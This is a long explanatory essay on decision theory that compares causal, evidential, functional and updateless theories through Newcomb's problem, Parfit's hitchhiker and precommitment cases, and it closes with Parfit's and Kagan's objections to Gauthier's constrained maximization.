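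As she types, she values one box at 0.9 × $10, or $9, and both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11, or $2. If she later sees that the box is empty, she will value one box at $0 and both at $1. If she sees that it is full, she will value them at $10 and $11. So whatever she sees, she will hope she typed "both", and she knows this while typing "one".

Suppose Mary thinks beforehand that she is equally likely to make either choice. Her overall probability that the box is full is then 0.5. Looking will change this to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so on average it stays at 0.5. If Mary is a causalist, she uses only this probability, so she can't foresee her estimates rising or falling on average. If she is an evidentialist, she uses the probability that the box is full given that she takes only that box. This is 0.9 before she looks and will also become 1 or 0, but its average afterwards is 0.5. She can therefore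 foresee that the value she puts on taking one box will fall on average from $9 to $5, while the value she puts on taking both will rise on average from $2 to $6.

Arntzenius compares a person's later self to a friend who shares her aims and initial beliefs but knows more. If the friend could advise her without revealing the extra information, she should surely take the advice. An evidentialist who takes one box even though she knows her better-informed self will favour taking both is ignoring such advice.

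An evidentialist may pay to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein describe experimenters who will show the agent its contents unless she pays them $1. The predictor has reliably foreseen both whether she will pay and what she will take. If she looks, she will take both boxes, so she will almost certainly find the million missing. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably get the million, so she pays. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects $990,000 without looking and $11,000 if she looks, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look.

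Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information. Isaacs and Levinstein are less troubled, because paying the fee stops her later self from making a choice she now regards as worse. They think EDT does worse in a case where a prisoner pays to rig a warning light, although rigging it doesn't affect whether his captors will torture him.

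A blindfold would not help the hitchhiker, because by the time she reaches a cash machine in the city, she will almost certainly know that someone has driven her out of the desert. She needs the evidentialist's other option, committing herself early. Isaacs and Levinstein say that their agent would also prefer this, since committing to one-boxing would save her the $1.

### Precommitment

An agent can reconsider a resolution, so a precommitment has to do more than express one. It can, for example, change what she stands to gain by paying. Suppose the hitchhiker gives the driver, as security, a ring that is worth $1,500 to her. At the cash machine she can then pay $1,000 to get the ring back, and both theories advise her to do so.

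Schwarz discusses a more drastic kind of precommitment, which Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called *binding*. An agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. In the usual story, the hitchhiker has neither a ring nor the power to bind herself.

A causalist would welcome either method before the prediction, as the comparison with the smoking lesion showed. If a 99% accurate predictor will study her tomorrow, binding herself to one-boxing tonight raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to do it. If the offer comes after the predictor has finished, binding herself would cost her $1,000 without changing what is in the boxes, so she would pay almost that much to avoid it.

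The table shows how the two kinds of agent would respond to a chance to bind themselves to taking one box.

| When the offer comes | Causalist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the prediction, before seeing the contents | Refuses | Accepts, if she might otherwise look |
| After seeing the contents | Refuses | Refuses |

Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent could bind herself. Such an agent might take one box, but in his view she would not be deciding to take it, because her decision came earlier. He can therefore hold that nobody rationally decides to one-box, while allowing that a rational person might sometimes do it.

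Most people who met Newcomb's predictor would have had no warning. Schwarz reports that Wolfgang Spohn thinks everyone should therefore bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, in case the problem ever arises. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but someone bound to one-boxing in the original problem leaves with $1,000 and a committed two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which commitment is better without knowing which predictor is more likely to turn up. A commenter on his post answers that people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about people, and it makes the case for an early commitment depend on which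 predictors people are likely to meet.

### Rewriting the rule

An agent that could edit its own decision rule would not need to prepare for each problem separately. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what a program that follows CDT would change itself into. They begin with a program about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

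The program has two chances to edit itself, one before it is copied and one after. An edit made before the copying carries over to both players, so the program makes itself a cooperator and gets 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, each program can edit only itself after the copying, and it treats the other's choice as fixed. Cooperating then seems to lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so each program leaves its rule alone and gets 1. The program's goal is the same at both times, but after the copying its edit no longer causes its opponent to cooperate.

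Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causalist program would adopt a new rule of always doing what would have been best, judged by what it could causally influence at the moment of the edit. It would then keep faith with every judge whose prediction depended on how it was after the edit, and behave as before with any other judge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can you control the past* says that people have started calling this rule "Son-of-CDT". A person who adopted it last year would pay a driver who read her face tonight, but would still take both boxes from a predictor who had based his prediction on her school reports.

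This limit matters if someone has an old copy of the program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who stole the program's original code and now has a virus that will cost the program and the researcher $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can still edit itself before he decides. If the original code would lead the program to make an edit that ruled out paying, the researcher could foresee this and would leave the program alone. But a causalist program treats a prediction based on the stolen code as something it can no longer affect. It declines the edit because, if the virus is released, paying would lose it $100 million instead of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to prevent such an edit.

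### Is it rational to be inconsistent over time?

Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a serious flaw, since a program that began with CDT would never improve itself into a satisfactory decision-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory that advises its followers to stop using it as soon as they can is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that two causalists, Burgess and James Joyce, disagree and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Their source for Joyce's view is a 2015 conversation.

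Arntzenius tests for a different kind of consistency, asking whether an agent can foresee that new evidence will change how she ranks her acts. In Newcomb's problem the evidentialist can foresee such a change, so she fails the test, while the causalist passes. The causalist's advice does change, but only because she can no longer affect the prediction after a deadline. Arntzenius doesn't think CDT always avoids regret, and he proposes an amended version for other problems in which an agent regrets any decision as soon as she makes it.

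The best defence of the causalist is that the hitchhiker follows the same rule throughout, which is to do whatever will bring about the best result, but what she can bring about changes. In the desert, a binding commitment would cause the driver to rescue her, so she should make one if she can. In the city, paying would only leave her $1,000 poorer, because she can no longer affect the driver's prediction. Similarly, someone who would gladly have insured her house in January has no reason to pay for January's cover in February. If the hitchhiker bound herself in the desert, she has nothing left to decide at the cash machine, and if she didn't, paying now won't create that commitment.

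This answers the charge that the causalist contradicts herself, but it does not help a hitchhiker who cannot bind herself. The causalist has to say that such a person may reason perfectly and still die in the desert. She also has to defend a choice that her followers will rarely face, because a causalist who reaches the city knows that the driver has made a mistake he makes one time in a hundred. She can reply that how rarely a situation arises does not affect what to do in it, and that she is better off keeping the $1,000, however she got to the city.

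## How can a decision theory recommend keeping faith after the benefit has arrived?

Causal and evidential decision theory both evaluate the hitchhiker's act at the cash machine. By then she has already been rescued, so the act can't cause her rescue or be evidence of it, and neither theory recommends paying. A theory that recommends paying has to evaluate something other than that act. Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates the reasoning that leads to the act, because the hitchhiker could already go through that reasoning in the desert, while the driver was watching her face.

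### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate *subjunctive dependence* with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Both compute the same function, so their behaviour subjunctively depends on it. An occasional fault would weaken the connection, but each display would still provide some evidence about the other.

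Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Their displays would agree, even though they lack the shared history that could be a common cause of agreement between calculators on Earth.

On this account, ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, the display causes what she writes, and she would have written something else if the calculation had come out differently. A mere correlation is weaker. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

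The driver's decision can depend on the hitchhiker's reasoning even if the driver doesn't simulate her brain. To know whether her promise is honest, the hitchhiker has to work through the same argument she will face later at the cash machine, and her expression shows the driver what she concluded. Her forecast in the desert and her decision in the city are like two calculators doing the same sum, and the driver responds to the forecast.

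In the smoking problem, the lesion causes cancer but does not forecast the agent's choice, so FDT recommends that she smoke. FDT also recommends that she take one box from a predictor who models her well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently do both.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in nearly the same form:

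CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(act = *a*), *x*)

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*V* is the utility of the outcome, E stands for its expected value, *x* is everything the agent has observed, and *P* is her probabilities. *G* is a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

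While a causalist sets her physical act, an FDT agent sets the answer that her decision procedure gives when its inputs are *P*, *G* and *x*. Her diagram must therefore contain a node for that answer. This isn't harmfully circular, because she can name the answer before she knows what it is.

The formulas also use *x* differently. The causalist conditions on it, so she discards every possibility in which she observes something else. In the FDT formula, *x* only identifies which of the procedure's answers the agent is varying, such as its answer when she finds herself in the city, so possibilities in which she never gets there still count.

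### At the cash machine

The hitchhiker now knows she is in the city. She considers each answer her decision procedure could give in that situation, holding fixed the price of the ride, the driver's 99% accuracy and everything else that doesn't depend on the answer. In her diagram, arrows run from the answer to the driver's prediction, from the prediction to the ride, and from the ride to whether she reaches a cash machine.

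She first sets the answer to "pay", in which case the driver would very probably have foreseen payment and driven her to the city, where she would hand over $1,000. She then sets it to "refuse", in which case the driver would very probably have foreseen refusal and left her behind. These prospects are worth $989,010 and $10,000 by the earlier calculation, so she pays.

She thinks that if she were going to refuse, her decision procedure would have to give a different answer, and the driver would have responded to that answer instead. She doesn't suppose that a signal travels back in time from the cash machine to the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point against the idea that an agent who is nearly sure she has a good disposition can safely betray. When such an agent imagines betraying, she also imagines having a different disposition.

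It is still strange for someone in a city to decide what to do by imagining herself in a desert. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares disguise this when they describe what would happen "if" the agent acted differently. If an ordinary box is empty, the natural thing to say in English is that the agent would get an empty box by taking it, though Schwarz allows that another reading is possible when the predictor is highly reliable. He recommends dropping the claims about ordinary conditionals and saying openly that the agent should judge each act by what would be the case if FDT recommended it. That version fits the hitchhiker better, because in most of the possibilities she considers when judging refusal, she is stranded in the desert and never gets the chance to refuse.

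FDT doesn't let the agent imagine everything changing along with her decision. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein that Yudkowsky and Soares repeat, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she won't. An evidentialist who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound.

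An FDT agent refuses to pay, because her decision procedure's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, an agent who would pay expects to lose *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000, and one who would refuse expects to lose *t* × $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist also refuses, for the simpler reason that paying won't get rid of termites.

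### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai had reached similar advice eight years earlier. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm has its own source code *S* and an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output. Its choice settles what happens in any program that runs *S* on *X*, or that runs a differently written routine which always gives the same output as *S*. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program, so the output also has consequences through any predictor who reasons correctly about *S*.

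The algorithm calculates each output's expected utility from the probabilities it started with. It doesn't first eliminate the possibilities that *X* rules out and rescale the others, as an agent normally does when she updates on evidence. The approach was later named *updateless decision theory* for this reason. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, that name does not appear in Dai's original post of 13 August 2009.

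An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, a program draws balls from an urn containing five red and five white ones, and the agent must state the chance that each ball will be red. The best rule for turning past draws into predictions gives 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. An agent who updated in the normal way would give the same answers. The two methods differ only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she observes something else, as it does when a judge predicts that response.

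Dai's first version still chose one output at a time, for the input that had actually arrived. A revision that he published in 2010 chooses a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = the sum, over every course of events *E*, of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent can do this calculation before observing anything. Afterwards she only has to look up what the best policy says about the situation she is in.

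The table does this for the four policies in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor predicts with 99% accuracy what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
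| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to keep faith only when the benefit has arrived. If the predictor has misjudged the agent and left the box empty, she takes the $1,000, since his decision did not depend on what she would do in that case. Taking it adds only $10 on average because he rarely makes this mistake.

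### Where acts and policies come apart

An agent could reach the same policy by considering one observation at a time. Let *q* be the chance that she would take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box. In the FDT calculation, leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10*q*, and taking it is worth $10,010 + $990*q*. Leaving it is worth at least $979,010 more for any value of *q*, so she can decide what to do with a full box without knowing how she would respond to an empty one.

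An agent's best choice sometimes depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent who sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they give her nothing unless the two choices match. She should always ask for $20. But suppose the coin lands heads and she chooses only her response to heads, while estimating her response to tails. If she assigns probability *r* to having asked for $10 after tails, then asking for $10 now is better whenever 10*r* > 20(1 − *r*), or *r* > 2/3. An agent with this belief about herself asks for $10 after heads, and by the same reasoning she may ask for $10 after tails, which would make her belief correct.

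An agent who chooses a policy avoids this coordination problem. She compares "$20 either way", which is worth $20, with "$10 either way", which is worth $10, and the two mixed policies, which are worth nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses policies, although their formula is for choosing acts. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The coin problem is one of these if the simulated agent counts as a second agent. The driver and the predictor pose no such coordination problem, because each looks at the agent's response to a single situation.

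### Timeless and cohesive decision theory

FDT grew out of the theory in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which adds nodes to causal diagrams to represent the results of abstract computations and treats the agent's decision as one of these results. Yudkowsky claimed that the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, agrees with CDT in cases like the smoking lesion, and allows two players to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He also argued that an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory and could modify herself would choose to imitate a timeless agent in a large class of problems.

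Adding these items to the diagram isn't enough to get the hitchhiker to pay. If she first conditions on being in the city, she discards the possibilities in which the driver left her behind, and paying looks like a pure loss again. She also needs the other change in the FDT formula, which is to use an observation to determine which answer to vary without eliminating any possibilities. Updateless theory includes that change from the start.

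According to LessWrong, timeless decision theory developed out of CDT, while Dai's theory stays closer to EDT. LessWrong also quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of diagrams and hopes for an account in which the agent simply conditions on her own output while still uncertain what it is.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule without referring to algorithms. His *Binding and its Consequences* (2010), which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, is about agents who would do better if they could bind themselves. Under his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent carries out the complete plan that was best according to her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. In the hitchhiker's case, that plan includes paying drivers who can read her. She has the plan before the driver arrives, so she doesn't need to bind herself when they meet.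 His theory relies on the authority of the agent's initial beliefs, while FDT relies on a claim about what depends on her decision procedure.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. A causalist and an evidentialist would both precommit to leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that leaving it is rational even for someone who hasn't precommitted. Precommitting requires foresight and can take a lot of resources, and an FDT agent gets the same benefit without it.

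The causalist accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. At the cash machine she can still pay or refuse, but the driver has already made the prediction, so she can no longer behave "predictably" as though she had bound herself.

In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz rejects a more general principle that could support the argument, namely that if a plan is best, each act in it is also best once the agent has carried out the earlier ones. Schwarz gives an example with two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box containing $7. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and the agent may take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which one she would take if she went in, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

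Suppose the agent thinks she would be equally likely to take either box. A causalist then values "go right and take the black box" and "go right and take the white box" at $5 each, so the best complete plan is to go left for $7. But if she considers only which door to open, she expects to find $10 in whichever box she ends up taking, so going right is better, and following the best plan would mean opening the wrong door.

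An FDT agent would not be troubled, because she would value the plans differently. The psychologist's prediction depends on her decision procedure, so she would value going right and taking the black box at about $10. The example shows that a causalist has a principled reason to separate good plans from good acts, but it can't show that she is right to value plans causally, which is what the two sides disagree about.

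The argument from precommitment also supports acts that many people would find harder to accept than paying the driver. In *counterfactual mugging*, which Dai uses as an example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. Someone who starts with $100 can expect to finish with $5,050 if she would pay and $100 if she wouldn't, so before the toss she would want to commit to paying. An updateless agent therefore pays when the coin lands heads, even though the predictor has given her nothing and never will.

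LessWrong notes that the causalist's willingness to commit in this case depends on when she gets the chance. If the predictor works from a detailed scan of her, she would commit before the scan but not after it, even if the coin had not yet landed. The evidentialist would commit at any time before she saw the result. The advice to "act as you would have precommitted to act" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when the commitment would have been made. Updateless theory puts it before any observation, so the agent should go back to the beliefs she had then.

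An agent who pays drivers because this was the best policy has the same reason to carry out threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat after a theft would leave her worse off, but updateless theory still recommends it if the threat makes theft rare enough.

One response is to keep the advice to pay but give up the claim that it comes from a theory of rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the reason to pay is something like "cooperating with your past self". On this view, the causalist may be right about which act serves the hitchhiker best now, but the hitchhiker owes it to her earlier self, who needed the driver's trust, to pay. Readers who find FDT absurd may find this easier to accept, but it needs to be supported by a reason for a self-interested agent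 to honour such an obligation.

### The argument from information

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT agents never expect information to make them worse off. The payoffs in the policy table support this claim for the boxes. With an opaque box and a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent expects $990,000. With transparent boxes she expects $990,010, because she can take the $1,000 when she sees that the second box is empty. Unlike an evidentialist, she would never pay to avoid seeing inside the boxes.

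A causalist wouldn't pay for one either, since she takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside. The argument therefore gives an evidentialist a reason to look for another theory but gives a causalist no reason to prefer FDT.

The principle behind the argument also has exceptions. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that an informed decision is always at least as good in expectation as an uninformed one. Schwarz thinks this is plainly false as a general claim. If a judge rewards only people who haven't looked in the box, anyone who looks loses the reward, including an FDT agent. FDT avoids a narrower kind of harm, in which information hurts an agent because of what she will then decide to do.

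Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their persuasive force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more of what they want.

### Supposing that a function had a different answer

Suppose the hitchhiker's procedure outputs "pay" when it is given her beliefs and the fact that she is in the city. It does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate refusing, she has to suppose that the same procedure outputs "refuse" on the same inputs. Philosophers call such a supposition *counterpossible*. They usually work out what would follow from a false supposition by considering possible worlds in which it is true, but this one is true in no possible world.

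The hard part of applying the formula is drawing the diagram *G*, which has to show what else would change if the procedure's answer changed. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for arrows that start from a mathematical fact, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

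Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. He first considers mathematicians, who prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Reasoning this way, the hitchhiker would conclude that if her procedure returned "refuse", the driver would both leave her in the desert and rescue her.

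Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent, meaning that they no longer obey the usual laws. While she entertains the supposition, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on belief and preference, applies to FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires suppositions to leave the agent's probabilities coherent.

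He also asks what else would change if the agent's procedure gave a different answer to the hitchhiker's problem. The same procedure answers countless other problems, and those answers might change too. If the agent can't hold those other answers fixed, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares replied to the general complaint in their paper, before Schwarz published his report. They describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. An FDT agent needs only enough of this ability to work out how a predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure gave a different answer, and people do that fairly well without a theory.

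The comparison with the twin prime conjecture works best for an agent who hasn't worked out what she will do, since mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. It works less well once she is almost certain that her procedure outputs "pay", as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a competent FDT agent to be. They are right that the answer is easy to see in the driver's case, because a hitchhiker who was going to refuse would have been lying. But harder cases need a rule, and FDT gives no method for deciding, for instance, whether an arrow should run from the agent's procedure to the library records in Neal's town.

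Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in the present decision problem". Such agents could exist, so this is an ordinary supposition. It would serve the hitchhiker well, because if she were the kind of agent who refuses to pay, she would have looked like a liar and the driver would have left her. Schwarz can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on holding fixed that the agent follows FDT.

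They had considered a related idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They objected that the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep his prediction in line with her act, she would have to imagine every predictor of her actual function predicting as if it behaved like the other one, which is the original problem again. This objection seems less serious when the judge examines the agent herself, because he would have examined a different sort of person and predicted accordingly. It is more serious when the agent plays against an exact copy in another room, because supposing that only *she* is a different kind of agent implies nothing about the copy. Schwarz's version may therefore be enough for the case of the driver but lose some of the cooperation between copies that FDT is meant to secure.

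Yudkowsky and Soares also say that causalists are no better off. They argue that in a deterministic world an agent can take only one act, so a causalist who imagines taking another is imagining something that can't happen. She also holds fixed the procedure that produced her actual choice, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies that causalists do this. When he asks what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her reasoning led her to take one box and that the contents stayed the same. This scenario is false but not contradictory, since the predictor could have made a mistake.

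Work from 2026 compares decision rules without supposing anything impossible. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposes a "personal decision theory", in which an agent maximises her own model of what her utility would be under each act. The paper judges theories by supposing that someone imposes one on a whole population, for example through education, and shows that personal decision theory does best under certain assumptions. With the policy-reading predictor in the paper on infra-Bayesian learning agents, every policy likewise has an ordinary expected payoff. An educator or a programmer can make such comparisons because different people or programs can follow different rules. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine already has a rule, and FDT still requires her to work out what would have happened if that same rule had given a different answer.

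## If it pays to be trustworthy, is each trustworthy act rational?

Functional decision theory recommends paying the driver, but its argument depends on supposing that a fixed procedure had given a different answer. The philosopher David Gauthier defended keeping faith without that supposition. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared people with different dispositions and argued that trustworthy people do better because others can partly tell who is trustworthy. He concluded that it is rational both to be trustworthy and to act as a trustworthy person does, even when betrayal would bring a greater benefit. His critics mostly accept that the disposition can be worth having, but deny that this makes the act rational.

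### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells Hume's story of the two farmers without the usual reasons for keeping faith. The farmer whose crops ripen first is indifferent to his neighbour and is about to retire to Florida. He is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it. He can't do that if he knows he will have no good reason to keep his word, and he will know this if he always does whatever will be best for him from that moment on.

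Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, sets out the general argument, which comes to four steps:

1. Someone who always did what was best for herself would intend to break her promises whenever breaking them paid.
2. People are translucent, so others would often detect this intention and exclude her from agreements that benefit everyone who joins.
3. She would therefore do better if she were really trustworthy, which makes trustworthiness a rational disposition.
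4. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, so it is rational for her to keep a promise even when she knows that breaking it would be better for her.

Gauthier's trustworthy agent is a *constrained maximizer*. She cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate with her, and otherwise does the best she can for herself. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, explains why this disposition does better than simpler ones. People who always betray can't get constrained maximizers to cooperate with them, and people who always cooperate miss the gains from betraying those who would cooperate regardless. Gauthier gave a formula for how accurately people must judge each other's dispositions for constraint to be advantageous, given who else is in the population.

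An agent would do even better by looking trustworthy without being so. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent to manage it. Parfit reports that Gauthier later dropped this claim and said only that the advantages of being able to promise sincerely probably outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those advantages could be if insincere promises work just as well, and concludes that the argument still needs translucency. He grants translucency for the sake of argument and attacks the fourth step.

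### A bomb and a coconut

Parfit tests that step by applying it to a less appealing disposition than trustworthiness. Two castaways share a desert island, and each can read the other's character. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by being disposed to carry out his threats. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, because threatening a person who plainly won't give in is pointless. He succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

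Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better. The castaway meets this condition, so he acts rationally if he keeps the coconut, even though he knows that the bomb will kill him. According to Parfit, Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* with the words "We are unmoved".

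He later also required that the agent, when he acts, still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. A castaway who is about to die for refusing to give up a coconut no longer has that reason, so he may hand it over.

Parfit then changes the castaway's history. If he had not learned to ignore threats, he would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying an order that turned out to be fatal. Acquiring the disposition has therefore made his life go better, even if it kills him today, so refusing is again rational under Gauthier's revised condition. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut, and he can't justify refusing by saying that he prefers death to slavery.

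Gauthier has to agree that the castaway should now get rid of his disposition if he can. Parfit argues that if keeping a disposition is irrational, the good it once did can't make acting on it rational. He allows that someone might irrationally remain self-interested and still act rationally in looking after himself. But that act would be rational because it was good for him, and ignoring the bomb threat is not good for the castaway.

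One could object that the castaway should have adopted a subtler disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier replied that any exception might have made the disposition less useful beforehand. A bomber who could see the exception would know which threats to make. Parfit adds that if people who ignore threats can build exceptions into their dispositions, people who keep promises can too. The hitchhiker could then be trustworthy except towards drivers who can't make her pay, and no discerning driver would take her.

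### The robber and the drug

Gauthier could avoid both deaths by requiring that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. It would then be rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that having it now is making her life go better. The castaway's disposition is about to kill him, so he can give up the coconut no matter how much the disposition helped him in the past.

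This version has trouble with a case that Parfit takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats now have no effect on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug was rational, but while its effects last, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

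Gauthier called these acts rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the acts serve no purpose. The robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the burning and the beating achieve nothing. But they still come from a disposition that is protecting the family at that moment, so on Gauthier's view they are still rational, provided they do less harm than the disposition does good. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He says that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate them.

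A defender of Gauthier might say that madness isn't the right kind of disposition. Gauthier said that his argument "identifies practical rationality with utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose", and a man who burns what he wants to keep isn't really choosing. This reply would exclude the drug case but not the castaway's, because the castaway understands his situation and decides in light of it.

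### A promise broken secretly and swiftly

If a disposition must be useful at the time of acting, trustworthiness often fails the test. It is useful while a person is negotiating an agreement, and it remains useful if she has to keep one promise while negotiating the next. But Parfit points out that a person could break some promises "secretly and swiftly", to her own advantage. It would then be best for her to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to break the promise, as it would be for the hitchhiker at the cash machine.

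Gauthier could deny that such betrayals stay secret. Parfit replies that this falls back on the ancient claim that honesty is always the best policy, and abandons what was new in Gauthier's theory. Or Gauthier could say that a truly trustworthy person is unable to betray, so betrayal can't be rational for her. But suppose the castaway wants to hand over the coconut and can't bring himself to do it. His inability might excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make it rational for him to bring about his own death.

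The table applies the three versions of Gauthier's claim to these cases, with a hitchhiker who made herself trustworthy in the desert.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Castaway and coconut | Castaway whom the disposition once saved | Man on the drug | Hitchhiker in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it was reasonable to acquire it | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Mad acts are rational | Pay |
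| acquiring it did make life better | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Mad acts are rational | Pay |
| having it now makes life better | Hand it over | Hand it over | Mad acts are rational | Keep the money |

Gauthier needs a version that tells the hitchhiker to pay without telling either castaway to die, and none of these does.

### Kagan's objection

Gauthier also had to explain why anyone should prefer his account of rationality to the standard one. On the standard account, which Parfit labels S, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. On Gauthier's account, G, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent can expect to be best for her. Gauthier originally used S to argue for G. He argued that people who believed G would do better, perhaps because it is hard to become disposed to do what one thinks irrational. According to S, it is therefore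 rational to believe G, and Gauthier concluded that G is the true theory.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected in a letter to Parfit that S and G contradict each other, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, G may be true, but S's recommendation to believe G doesn't support it, because a false theory is no guide to what people should believe. Either way, the argument fails to establish G.

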